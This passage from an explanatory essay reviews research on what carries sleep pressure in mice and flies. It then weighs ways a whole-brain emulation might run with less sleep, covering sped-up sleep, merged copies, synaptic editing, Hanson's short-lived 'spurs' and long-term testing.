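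Blocking the kinases has the opposite effect. *Nuts and bolts of the salt-inducible kinases (SIKs)* reports that a drug that blocks SIK3 and its relatives reduced both the phosphorylation of these proteins and slow-wave activity, in sleep-deprived mice as well as in Sleepy mice. Tu, Zhou and Zhang (2023) explain in *SIK3-HDAC4 signaling pathway* that removing SIK3 also shortened NREM sleep and weakened its slow waves. So the pathway helps to cause sleep pressure.

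This leaves open whether the brain needs to undo the phosphorylation or only uses it to keep track of something else. *Sleep prevents brain phosphoproteome disruption to safeguard survival* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that undoing it is part of why the brain needs sleep. Mice kept in cages with about six millimeters of water on the floor lived for a median of 108 hours. None of the mice given soaked sponges to sleep on died in 20 days.

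After several days, Ma and colleagues returned some of the mice to dry cages. All of these mice had spent equally long in the water, but about 5 percent of those that still behaved fairly normally died, compared with 93 percent of those that had become very weak. Phosphorylation had changed at about a fifth of the measured sites in the brains of the very weak mice and hardly at all in the others. Eighty minutes of recovery sleep a day delayed the decline and restored normal phosphorylation.

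Dying could itself disturb phosphorylation, so comparing weak mice with healthier ones is not enough to show that the disturbance causes their decline. Better evidence comes from altering kinases or phosphatases in the brains of mice, which changed how the decline developed. But even if disturbed phosphorylation helps to kill sleep-deprived mice, it would be a danger only to living cells, not to software.

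The link between phosphorylation and sleep pressure is also less simple than the work on SIK3 suggests. In *Active zone plasticity couples sleep need to presynaptic hypophosphorylation*, Piao, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that when sleep pressure was high, there was less phosphorylation on the sending side of synapses and little change on the receiving side. An emulation would therefore need a more detailed rule than one in which phosphates build up until the animal sleeps.

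### Synapses that record time awake

Stronger synapses may create sleep pressure directly. *Frontal synaptic plasticity* (Iino and Shi, 2025) summarizes an experiment that Iino, Shi and others published in 2024. The team gave mice an engineered protein that enlarges dendritic spines when a drug is present, which strengthens the synapses on them. Strengthening synapses on excitatory neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, increased NREM sleep and made slow waves stronger. Sleep did not change when the team strengthened synapses in the visual cortex or on inhibitory prefrontal neurons.

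The spines in the prefrontal cortex shrank back during NREM sleep, and the extra sleepiness ended within hours. In the visual cortex, the synapses stayed strong for more than a day. When the team blocked an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen synapses, slow waves did not increase after sleep loss. Similarly, extra amounts of a protein that strengthens synapses made flies sleep more, and reducing such proteins made them sleep less, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of Memory Consolidation That Operate During Sleep*.

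Stronger excitatory connections may make a brain sleepy. In a computer model, inhibition kept the network's activity steady when these connections were moderately strong. When they were stronger, the network became unstable and, without any chemical sleep signal, began to alternate between firing and silence, as the cortex does in NREM sleep.

Ba, Harding and colleagues (2026), in *Wake-active brainstem GABA neurons signal sleep pressure by upregulating AMPA receptors*, found strengthened synapses in a much smaller circuit. They studied inhibitory neurons in the oral pontine reticular nucleus, part of the mouse brainstem. These neurons are normally most active in waking and REM sleep. After five hours of sleep deprivation, they became much more active during NREM sleep, and their activity returned to normal by the third hour of recovery.

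To find out why, the researchers examined the neurons' synapses. After sleep loss, synapses in this region had about twice as much of the AMPA receptor subunit GluA1, and the increase was still there an hour into recovery sleep. GluA1 did not increase in the cerebellum, the comparison region. Recordings from single neurons confirmed that the synapses had changed, as the current through AMPA receptors, relative to the current through another type of glutamate receptor, was about 50 percent larger than in rested mice.

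Ba and colleagues activated these neurons with a drug, which increased the mice's NREM sleep for three hours. They then destroyed about 85 percent of the neurons in other mice. After five hours of sleep deprivation, ordinary mice had stronger slow waves and recovered all their lost sleep within 19 hours. The mice with the destroyed neurons had no increase in slow waves and recovered only 53 percent of their lost sleep.

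This is strong evidence that the neurons drive recovery sleep. The role of the receptors is less certain, because nobody blocked the increase in GluA1 to see whether the mice would still recover lost sleep. The GluA1 measurements also came from tissue with several types of neuron. Something besides these neurons must also carry sleep pressure, since the mice without them still recovered about half their lost sleep.

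If Ba and colleagues are right, waking strengthens these brainstem synapses much as Tononi and Cirelli think it strengthens synapses in the cortex. But in the brainstem the stronger synapses would be useful, because they would record time awake and later produce sleep.

### Which carriers an emulation would contain

An emulation that represents only electrical signals and synapses would include some of these carriers and not others:

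| Carrier | What happens during waking | In the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Adenosine | Builds up as active cells release ATP | Absent unless the builders model it or its effects |
| Phosphates on synaptic proteins | Many accumulate, at least in mice | Absent as chemicals, but some of their effects on synapses must be copied |
| Synapses in the prefrontal cortex | Strengthen | Present |
| Synapses on the brainstem neurons | Gain AMPA receptors | Present as synaptic strength |

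Adenosine is a chemical by-product, so builders could leave it out, as they could the electron leak in a fly's mitochondria. They would then have to hold its effects at a constant level, as with immune signals. If they copied that level from someone at bedtime, the emulation might stay drowsy however much it slept.

Phosphorylation is harder to classify. Phosphates on GluA1 make synapses stronger, so an emulation that learns must include that effect in some form. It doesn't need the phosphates themselves, or any of their effects that matter only to living cells.

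If an emulation can still learn, its prefrontal and brainstem synapses would strengthen while it is awake. This would make it sleepy even if its builders did not deliberately model sleep pressure.

### Removing the sleepiness

If sleepiness tracks only waste or fuel, editing an emulation so that it never feels sleepy would just spare it pointless tiredness every evening. But if sleepiness also tracks synaptic saturation, the edit would remove a useful warning. The emulation would feel fresh and keep working as its synapses approached their limits, and it might notice nothing until it had trouble learning.

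In the closest animal experiment, Bjorness and Greene removed A1 receptors from excitatory neurons in the forebrains of some mice. They kept both these and ordinary mice walking on a slow treadmill for four hours, then let them rest for two, in eight cycles over 48 hours. The ordinary mice compensated with stronger slow waves, without sleeping longer than usual. The altered mice largely failed to compensate. When rested, they did as well as ordinary mice on a test of working memory (holding information in mind for a few seconds), but they did worse after the treadmill.

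This suggests that adenosine may help to meet the need for sleep as well as signal it. Adenosine strengthens slow waves, and the ON and OFF periods behind those waves seem to perform some of sleep's functions. An edit that removed adenosine's effects could therefore make the emulation's sleep less useful, as well as removing the signal that it needs sleep.

However, *Astrocyte-Derived Adenosine and A1 Receptor Activity Contribute to Sleep Loss-Induced Deficits* (2012) reports that adenosine causes some of the memory problems that follow sleep loss in mice. Adenosine could impair a tired brain while it is awake and still help it recover during sleep. An emulation without adenosine might therefore do better during one long day but worse over a week of short nights.

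The effect of the edit would also depend on where it acts. Closing only the gate that Lazarus and colleagues describe would keep the emulation awake while its sleep pressure continued to rise, and it could still sleep deeply later. This would be like a stronger, more precise form of caffeine, and it would be safer than editing the A1 receptors as long as someone eventually reopened the gate.

Some sleepiness may be impossible to remove separately from the need for sleep. If strong synapses alone make the cortex alternate between firing and silence, then they are both the need for sleep and the signal for it. In that case, an editor could silence the brainstem neurons and block adenosine, but the cortex would still have lapses as its synapses strengthened. Stopping the lapses would require weakening the synapses, changing how the network responds to them, or preventing them from strengthening.

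Even an intact sleepiness signal gives little further warning after the first few days awake. In the two-process model, sleep pressure reaches 90% of its maximum after 40 hours awake, 98% after three days and 99.9% after five. The model's equations are based on much shorter periods of waking, so the later figures are rough. But if synapses kept strengthening at a steady rate, the total strengthening would grow by about two-thirds between the third day and the fifth, while the emulation would feel hardly any sleepier.

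We don't know how much harm goes unnoticed when an animal loses the signal. The mice without the brainstem neurons slept less than ordinary mice even on normal days, but Ba and colleagues did not report whether their cortical synapses stayed stronger or their memory suffered. If the synapses returned to normal anyway, the missing sleep was probably not needed for renormalization. If they stayed strong, the mice still needed sleep that they no longer felt sleepy enough to get, and the same could happen to an emulation.

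## Ways to run an emulation with less sleep or none

An emulation could still need sleep after its sleepiness was removed. Its operators would then have to meet that need, and how hard that would be depends on what the builders put into the model.

### What each level of detail adds

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from general mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped that coarser models would do, and two suspected that parts of the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. From level 4 on, each level keeps what the previous one had and adds to it, so the quantities that sleep might restore enter the model in stages:

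| Level | What the model adds | Quantities related to sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spikes and the changing state of synapses | Synaptic strengths, firing rates, recent memories, emotional reactions |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, effects of neuromodulators | Effects of noradrenaline and acetylcholine, ions between cells |
| 6 | Metabolites and transmitters | ATP, glycogen, adenosine |
| 7 and 8 | Proteins, their states and gene activity | Amyloid, tau, immune signals, phosphates on synaptic proteins |

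Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as noradrenaline, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to include all their effects, because neuromodulators influence mood, consciousness and learning.

The computational functions of sleep can therefore arise at level 4 if synapses change with experience. Levels 5 and 6 mostly add chemicals that control sleep or cause sleepiness. The housekeeping functions arise when an emulation includes metabolites and proteins, so builders who include more chemistry than they need would also give the emulation more to clean up.

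Whether to include glial cells and whether to include the body are separate choices. Modeling glia as finely as neurons would take at least ten times the storage, but would increase the computation by much less, because glial signals change over seconds. It would also add astrocytes, which are one source of adenosine. The body's chemistry is simpler, with perhaps 2,500 compounds that mostly change no faster than glial signals. Including it would add hormones and immune signals.

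Builders can leave out the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week, if the emulation only has to work for a few days and doesn't need long-term memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect the scan to lose ongoing electrical activity and any neuromodulators that were spreading between cells, which would probably erase the last memories before the scan. It might also lose the adenosine that had built up by evening and made the person tired, while the synapses that had strengthened during the day stayed strong. A new emulation could then feel more rested than it was.

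An emulation that never sleeps could meet the roadmap's third success criterion, which requires only basic brain activity. Strictly speaking, it would fail the fourth even if it learned well, because that criterion requires the full range of human behavior, which includes sleeping. Few operators would mind that failure, but all of them should be concerned if the lack of sleep impaired learning.

### Brain models that never learn

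Some well-known models of animal brains need no sleep because their synapses never change while they run. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites several as early steps toward emulation. One is a 2024 model of the adult fruit fly's brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 125,000 neurons. Each connection's strength is based on the number of synapses in the scan and stays fixed. Another group trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion, but the model's connections also stay fixed once training ends. A model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons, also has fixed connections.

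These models don't show that an emulated fly or mouse could do without sleep, because the models don't learn either. A useful test would be to give Shiu's model the fly's own rules for changing synapses, run it for simulated weeks with and without sleep, and see whether it kept learning. Flies are good candidates because they sleep, learn and have brains small enough to map completely.

### What a night costs

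*The Age of Em* (2016), economist Robin Hanson's detailed study of how a society of emulations might function, estimates that an emulation's hardware cost is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory.

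At 1,000 times human speed, eight hours of sleep take

28,800 seconds / 1,000 = 28.8 seconds

But the emulation needs 1,000 times the usual computing power during those seconds. If an hour of sleep takes as much computation as an hour awake, which is likely in a detailed model, the night still uses a third of the day's computation. With W hours awake for every S hours asleep, the share of computation that goes to waking life is

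W / (W + S)

An emulation that sleeps 8 hours for every 16 awake spends two-thirds of its running time awake. Without sleep, it would be awake the whole time, so the same computation would give 50 percent more waking time. Cutting sleep to 4 hours for every 16 awake would raise the share to 80 percent and give 20 percent more waking time than the 8-hour schedule.

Builders could get part of this gain by choosing whom to scan, without editing anything. Some people manage on four to six hours of sleep a night for genetic reasons and don't seem to suffer for it, according to Knowable Magazine's *The ones who need little sleep*. A faithful emulation of someone who sleeps five hours would be awake 19 hours a day, about 19 percent more than one that needs eight hours of sleep.

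The table compares five ways to handle the rest. It counts computation in units of one waking hour, for 16 hours awake:

| Design | Time fully offline | Computation | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate sleep in full | 8 hours | 24 | Yes |
| Simulate it at 1,000 times the speed | 28.8 seconds | 24 | Yes |
| Run sleep-like activity region by region | None | 16 | No |
| Let a copy sleep, then merge | As long as merging takes | 24, plus the merging | No |
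| Edit synapses and memories directly | As long as editing takes | 16, plus the editing | No |

### Sleeping in full, slowly or quickly

Simulating sleep in full requires the least knowledge of what sleep is for, because a good enough simulation will also reproduce any functions that nobody has discovered.

However, an emulation has to be accurate in sleep as well as in waking. It runs in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony. In NREM sleep, neurons already switch on and off nearly together, and the timing of their spikes helps determine which synapses change. Builders who chose the longest step that gave normal waking behavior might therefore introduce small errors into sleep every night.

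Running sleep faster doesn't add to this problem, because the program goes through the same states in the same order. The emulated person could not tell the difference from their own experience. Faster sleep is therefore the best design for anyone who wants an emulation to stay faithful without being unavailable for hours.

Running an emulation's sleep at 1,000 times human speed requires fast hardware, but emulations could share it. Eight hours of sleep would take 28.8 seconds, so if each emulation slept after 16 hours awake, one machine could serve about 2,000 of them in turn, ignoring the time it takes to move their data. The machine would also have to be compact. The fastest signals cross a human brain in about a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that computers running one emulation at human speed can be at most 300 kilometers apart, or messages between them would arrive late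 even at the speed of light. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 300 meters.

If memory makes up much of the cost, speeding up sleep saves money as well as time, because the emulation occupies its memory for fewer hours. Suppose memory and computation each cost one unit per hour at normal speed. A day with eight hours of ordinary sleep then costs 48 units. If sleep is sped up so much that it takes almost no time, the day uses about 16 hours of memory and the same 24 hours' worth of computation, which cost about 40 units.

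An emulation that slept in half a minute would live through three of its own days for every two outside. Its internal clock would soon stop matching the sun, so it would need simulated daylight, and friends who slept at normal speed would find it asleep or ready for bed at odd hours. None of this seems serious. A bigger obstacle may be that early emulations could run more slowly than real brains, in which case a night might last days.

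### Sleeping one region at a time

Driessen and colleagues induced ON and OFF periods in patches of an awake mouse's cortex, and software could do the same in any part of an emulation. This saves computation because the sleep-like activity runs in neurons that the program is simulating anyway. The emulation could stay awake for 24 hours on the computation that previously gave it 16 waking hours, but some part of its brain would always be in the sleep-like state.

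Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the rest of the brain works. If the emulation gets through a fraction *q* of its normal work per hour, it comes out ahead when

24 × *q* > 16

so *q* has to exceed two-thirds. The rats reaching for sugar pellets had only 62 percent of their usual success after lapses in the frontal cortex, which would not be good enough, but a scheduler could do better by avoiding regions in use.

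The operators would need to know much more than in the first two designs: how long each region needs to sleep, which regions must sleep together, and how to keep the sleeping regions from disturbing the others. Consolidation is the hardest case, since replay seems to involve the hippocampus, the thalamus and the cortex at once. If these regions sleep at different times, each might renormalize its synapses while recent memories go unconsolidated. The emulation would keep the original's learning rules but pass through brain states that the original never had, so it would no longer be faithful.

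### A copy that sleeps while another works

Operators could also copy an emulation, let one copy sleep while the other keeps working, and later combine the two. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay about artificial minds in general, suggests that machines could do dream-like processing in parallel on a server farm instead of shutting down. That is plausible for networks designed to pool what they learn, but copies of a brain have no built-in way to do this.

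The neuron with ten synapses from the renormalization example illustrates the difficulty. It fires when its active inputs add up to at least 2.6. Suppose the operators copy it at the end of its first day, after it has learned its first pair. In the copy that sleeps, every synapse shrinks to 0.877 of its strength. In the copy that works, the neuron learns a second pair, whose synapses gain 0.5 each, while the other eight gain 0.05 each.

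| | First pair, each | Second pair, each | Other six, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the copies split | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Copy that slept | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Copy that worked | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Average of the two copies | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Both sets of changes added together | 1.37 | 1.42 | 0.97 |

Averaging the copies destroys the new memory, because the second pair then adds up to only 2.47 and can no longer make the neuron fire. Adding both sets of changes works better, since each pair then adds up to more than 2.6. But this returns the total strength to 11.4, where it was when the copies split, so the merged brain immediately needs another sleeping copy.

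Adding the two copies' changes doesn't always work. Suppose the sleeping copy had removed one synapse of the second pair, as REM sleep removes some new spines in mice. That synapse would end up at 0.50 after the merge, and the pair would add up to 1.92, too little to make the neuron fire. Or suppose the sleeping copy replayed the day's lesson while the working copy went on practicing it. If each copy raised the same synapse by 0.5, the merge would raise it by 1.0, twice what either copy had learned.

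The general problem is that sleep acts on what the brain has just learned. If x is the state of the brain when the copies split, L(x) its state after working and S(x) its state after sleeping, adding the changes gives

L(x) + S(x) − x

A person who worked and then slept would instead have reached S(L(x)). The two states match only if sleep makes the same changes with or without the extra work, and the main theories of consolidation and renormalization imply that the changes would differ.

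Merging the copies would be even harder with real brains. Each copy would grow synapses that the other lacked, with no obvious way to match them up. The working copy would store new events in the same hippocampal cells that the sleeping copy was using for replay. The operators would also have to choose which copy's train of thought the merged person would resume. If emulations have experiences, the operators might also have to ask whether merging two people who have lived apart for eight hours ends one of them.

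Copying and merging would take a lot of effort and save little, because the sleeping copy uses as much computation as ordinary sleep, and sped-up sleep achieves the same result with a half-minute interruption. The method makes sense only if the hardware can't run faster and the person can't stop working.

### Editing the synapses directly

The last design skips sleep and directly makes the changes that sleep would have made. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* points out that it is easy to stop the connections between artificial neurons from strengthening without limit, so the problem Tononi and Cirelli describe may not arise in such machines.

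Uniform rescaling would take very little computation. In the earlier example of a very simple neuron model, each neuron had 7,000 synapses and took 80,000 operations per second. Multiplying every synapse's strength once a day would take 7,000 operations per neuron, as many as running the emulation for less than a tenth of a second. The emulation could therefore keep nearly all of the 50 percent gain in waking time.

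Multiplying every synapse's strength by 0.877 each night would overcorrect after quiet days. If the neuron in the example gained only 0.5 in total strength per day instead of 1.4, its total would gradually fall from 10 to about 3.6, and eight of its ten inputs would have to be active at once to make it fire. Rescaling to a fixed total avoids this, but only if the operators know the right total for each region and type of synapse. Inhibitory synapses and the brainstem synapses that record time awake probably need different corrections from the rest.

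Selective weakening is harder because the program has to identify which synapses matter. Consolidation is harder still, because the operators would have to find a memory in the hippocampus, work out how the cortex would have represented it after months of replay, and write it there without damaging older memories. Linssen and Koene note that researchers can't yet read the meaning of neural activity in general. Doing all this for every memory would require a far better understanding of the brain than building an emulation does. A mistake could leave the person with plausible memories of things that never happened.

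This design is the least faithful of the five because it replaces some of the brain's rules. It could become the best if operators understood exactly what they were replacing. Until then, a cautious operator might use direct rescaling to shorten sleep and leave consolidation to real sleep.

### Hanson's workers

Hanson doesn't expect operators to have such skills. In the world of his book *The Age of Em*, brains remain poorly understood, and people can make only a limited set of small changes to them. In a talk with the same title, he makes the assumption stricter. An operator can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an emulation, but can't combine one person's memories with another's. That rules out merging and memory editing, and leaves ordinary sleep, fast sleep and clever use of copies.

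Competition drives wages in this world down to little more than the cost of hardware, so ems, as Hanson calls the emulations, work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours in each of their own days, or 84 hours in a seven-day week. To picture their lives, Hanson asked readers of the blog Overcoming Bias what people give up when they work 80 hours a week or more. The survey figures in the post suggest that people cut back on other things before sleep. Americans in 2010 slept 8.38 hours on weekdays and 9.34 on weekend days, a difference of about 10 percent, but they socialized only about half as much on weekdays.

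Most of the work in Hanson's world is done by "spurs", copies that start fresh at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by the end of it. Many last only an hour. In the talk, the main copy has to rest before the next day, while the short-lived copies only work. Hanson estimates that this makes labor two or three times cheaper. This is consistent with the hours saved, since an emulation that works 12 hours in 24 runs for two hours per hour of work, and one that works eight runs for three.

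Sleep accounts for much of this cost. If an em worked 12 hours, slept eight and had four hours of leisure, removing only the sleep would cut the cost of its work by a third. Ending the em right after work instead would halve the cost, but nobody would remember the day.

Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers 20 years of two-hour working days. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next morning. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours, and the survivor had 22 hours left for leisure and sleep. If the survivor slept for eight of those hours, sleep took up 0.4 percent of all the time the copies lived.

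Avoiding sleep in these ways sacrifices learning. What 999 of the plumbers learned that day is lost, and an operator who keeps resetting a worker to a well-rested state loses whatever the worker learned between resets. Hanson acknowledges this drawback, writing in a 2016 comment on Econlib that workers in many jobs become more useful as they learn about customers, tools and suppliers. Spurs therefore suit short, self-contained tasks, and some emulations still have to learn and sleep so that their copies are useful.

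Short-lived copies, or spurs, also get tired within their working day. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson uses figures from research on mental fatigue, in which performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6 percent, and six minutes of rest restore it. A spur that runs for only an hour can end before it needs the break. This tiredness builds up much faster than the need for sleep, and rest while awake is enough to relieve it.

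Hanson writes that even poor ems "need not suffer" exhaustion. In his Econlib critique, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten ems with exhaustion to make them work harder. Hanson answers in the book that employers today rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if treated this way, and that slave labor systems have used pain freely. The worry applies to sleep because an owner who can run an emulation without rest can also leave its sleepiness in place. If the copy will end that day, the owner has no later performance to protect.

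### Testing for slow harm

Operators who cut an emulation's sleep would need to know whether it was changing in unintended ways. Linssen and Koene propose testing both the emulation's network and the emulated person. The network tests compare properties such as how often neurons fire, how synchronized they are and how they respond to stimulation. The tests of the person cover attention, planning, language, motor skill and memory, including memories that only this person would have.

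The goal of testing is a match with the original, not a high score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. An emulation edited to need less sleep might do better than the original on a long afternoon of tests because it wasn't tired. Testers should treat that improvement as a departure from the original and look into it.

Linssen and Koene suggest running the first full set of tests right after the upload. People may change a lot after adapting to life without a body, which would make later comparisons hard to interpret. They also warn that running an emulation for a long time in too little detail could damage it, and that its operator might be liable.

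Copying an emulation allows a better comparison than any sleep laboratory can make. Testers could start several identical copies in the same simulated surroundings, then let half sleep normally and put the rest on the new schedule. All the copies would come from the same upload, so its effects would not distort the comparison. Each group should include several copies because noise makes even identical emulations drift apart. Testers could use the spread among the copies that slept normally to estimate how much difference chance alone produces.

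Four measurements would be especially useful over the following weeks:

- **Synapses.** Testers can read the strengths directly and watch for regions where the total keeps rising or many synapses approach their maximum.
- **New learning.** The copies learn fresh material of equal difficulty each week, to reveal whether learning is getting slower.
- **Consolidation.** In a separate copy from each group, testers silence the hippocampus and ask about events from several weeks earlier. Whatever the copy still remembers has reached the cortex.
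- **Recovery sleep.** At the end, the copies on the new schedule sleep normally. Unusually strong slow waves would suggest that a need had built up, unless the edit had also weakened the waves themselves.

Mood needs the same long comparison.

A few weeks may be too short to test whether consolidation is working. In the earlier model of a memory backlog, emulations with and without consolidation differed by only 7 percentage points after a month. A tester who asked each emulation about 100 memories from a single day could easily miss that difference. The tester would need roughly 400 memories for the gap to reach twice the usual sampling error, and roughly 1,800 to detect consolidation at half the normal rate. After a year, roughly 20 memories would be enough to show that consolidation had stopped.

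On hardware that ran the copies at 1,000 times human speed, the year-long test would finish in less than nine hours, although it would take as much computation as a year at normal speed. The copies would need companions running equally fast and a world rich enough to give them something worth remembering. Early emulations that ran slower than a human brain could not be tested this way, so the first people to consider cutting an emulation's sleep would be the least able to test the effects in advance.

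Backups limit the damage from a harmful edit. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. If harm appeared after six months, operators could restore the person from before the change, but the restored person would have lost those six months. If emulations have experiences, testing is also a problem, because some test copies would spend a simulated year on a schedule that might be hurting them. Passing every test wouldn't prove an edit safe. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient, and researchers haven't agreed on what it should contain.
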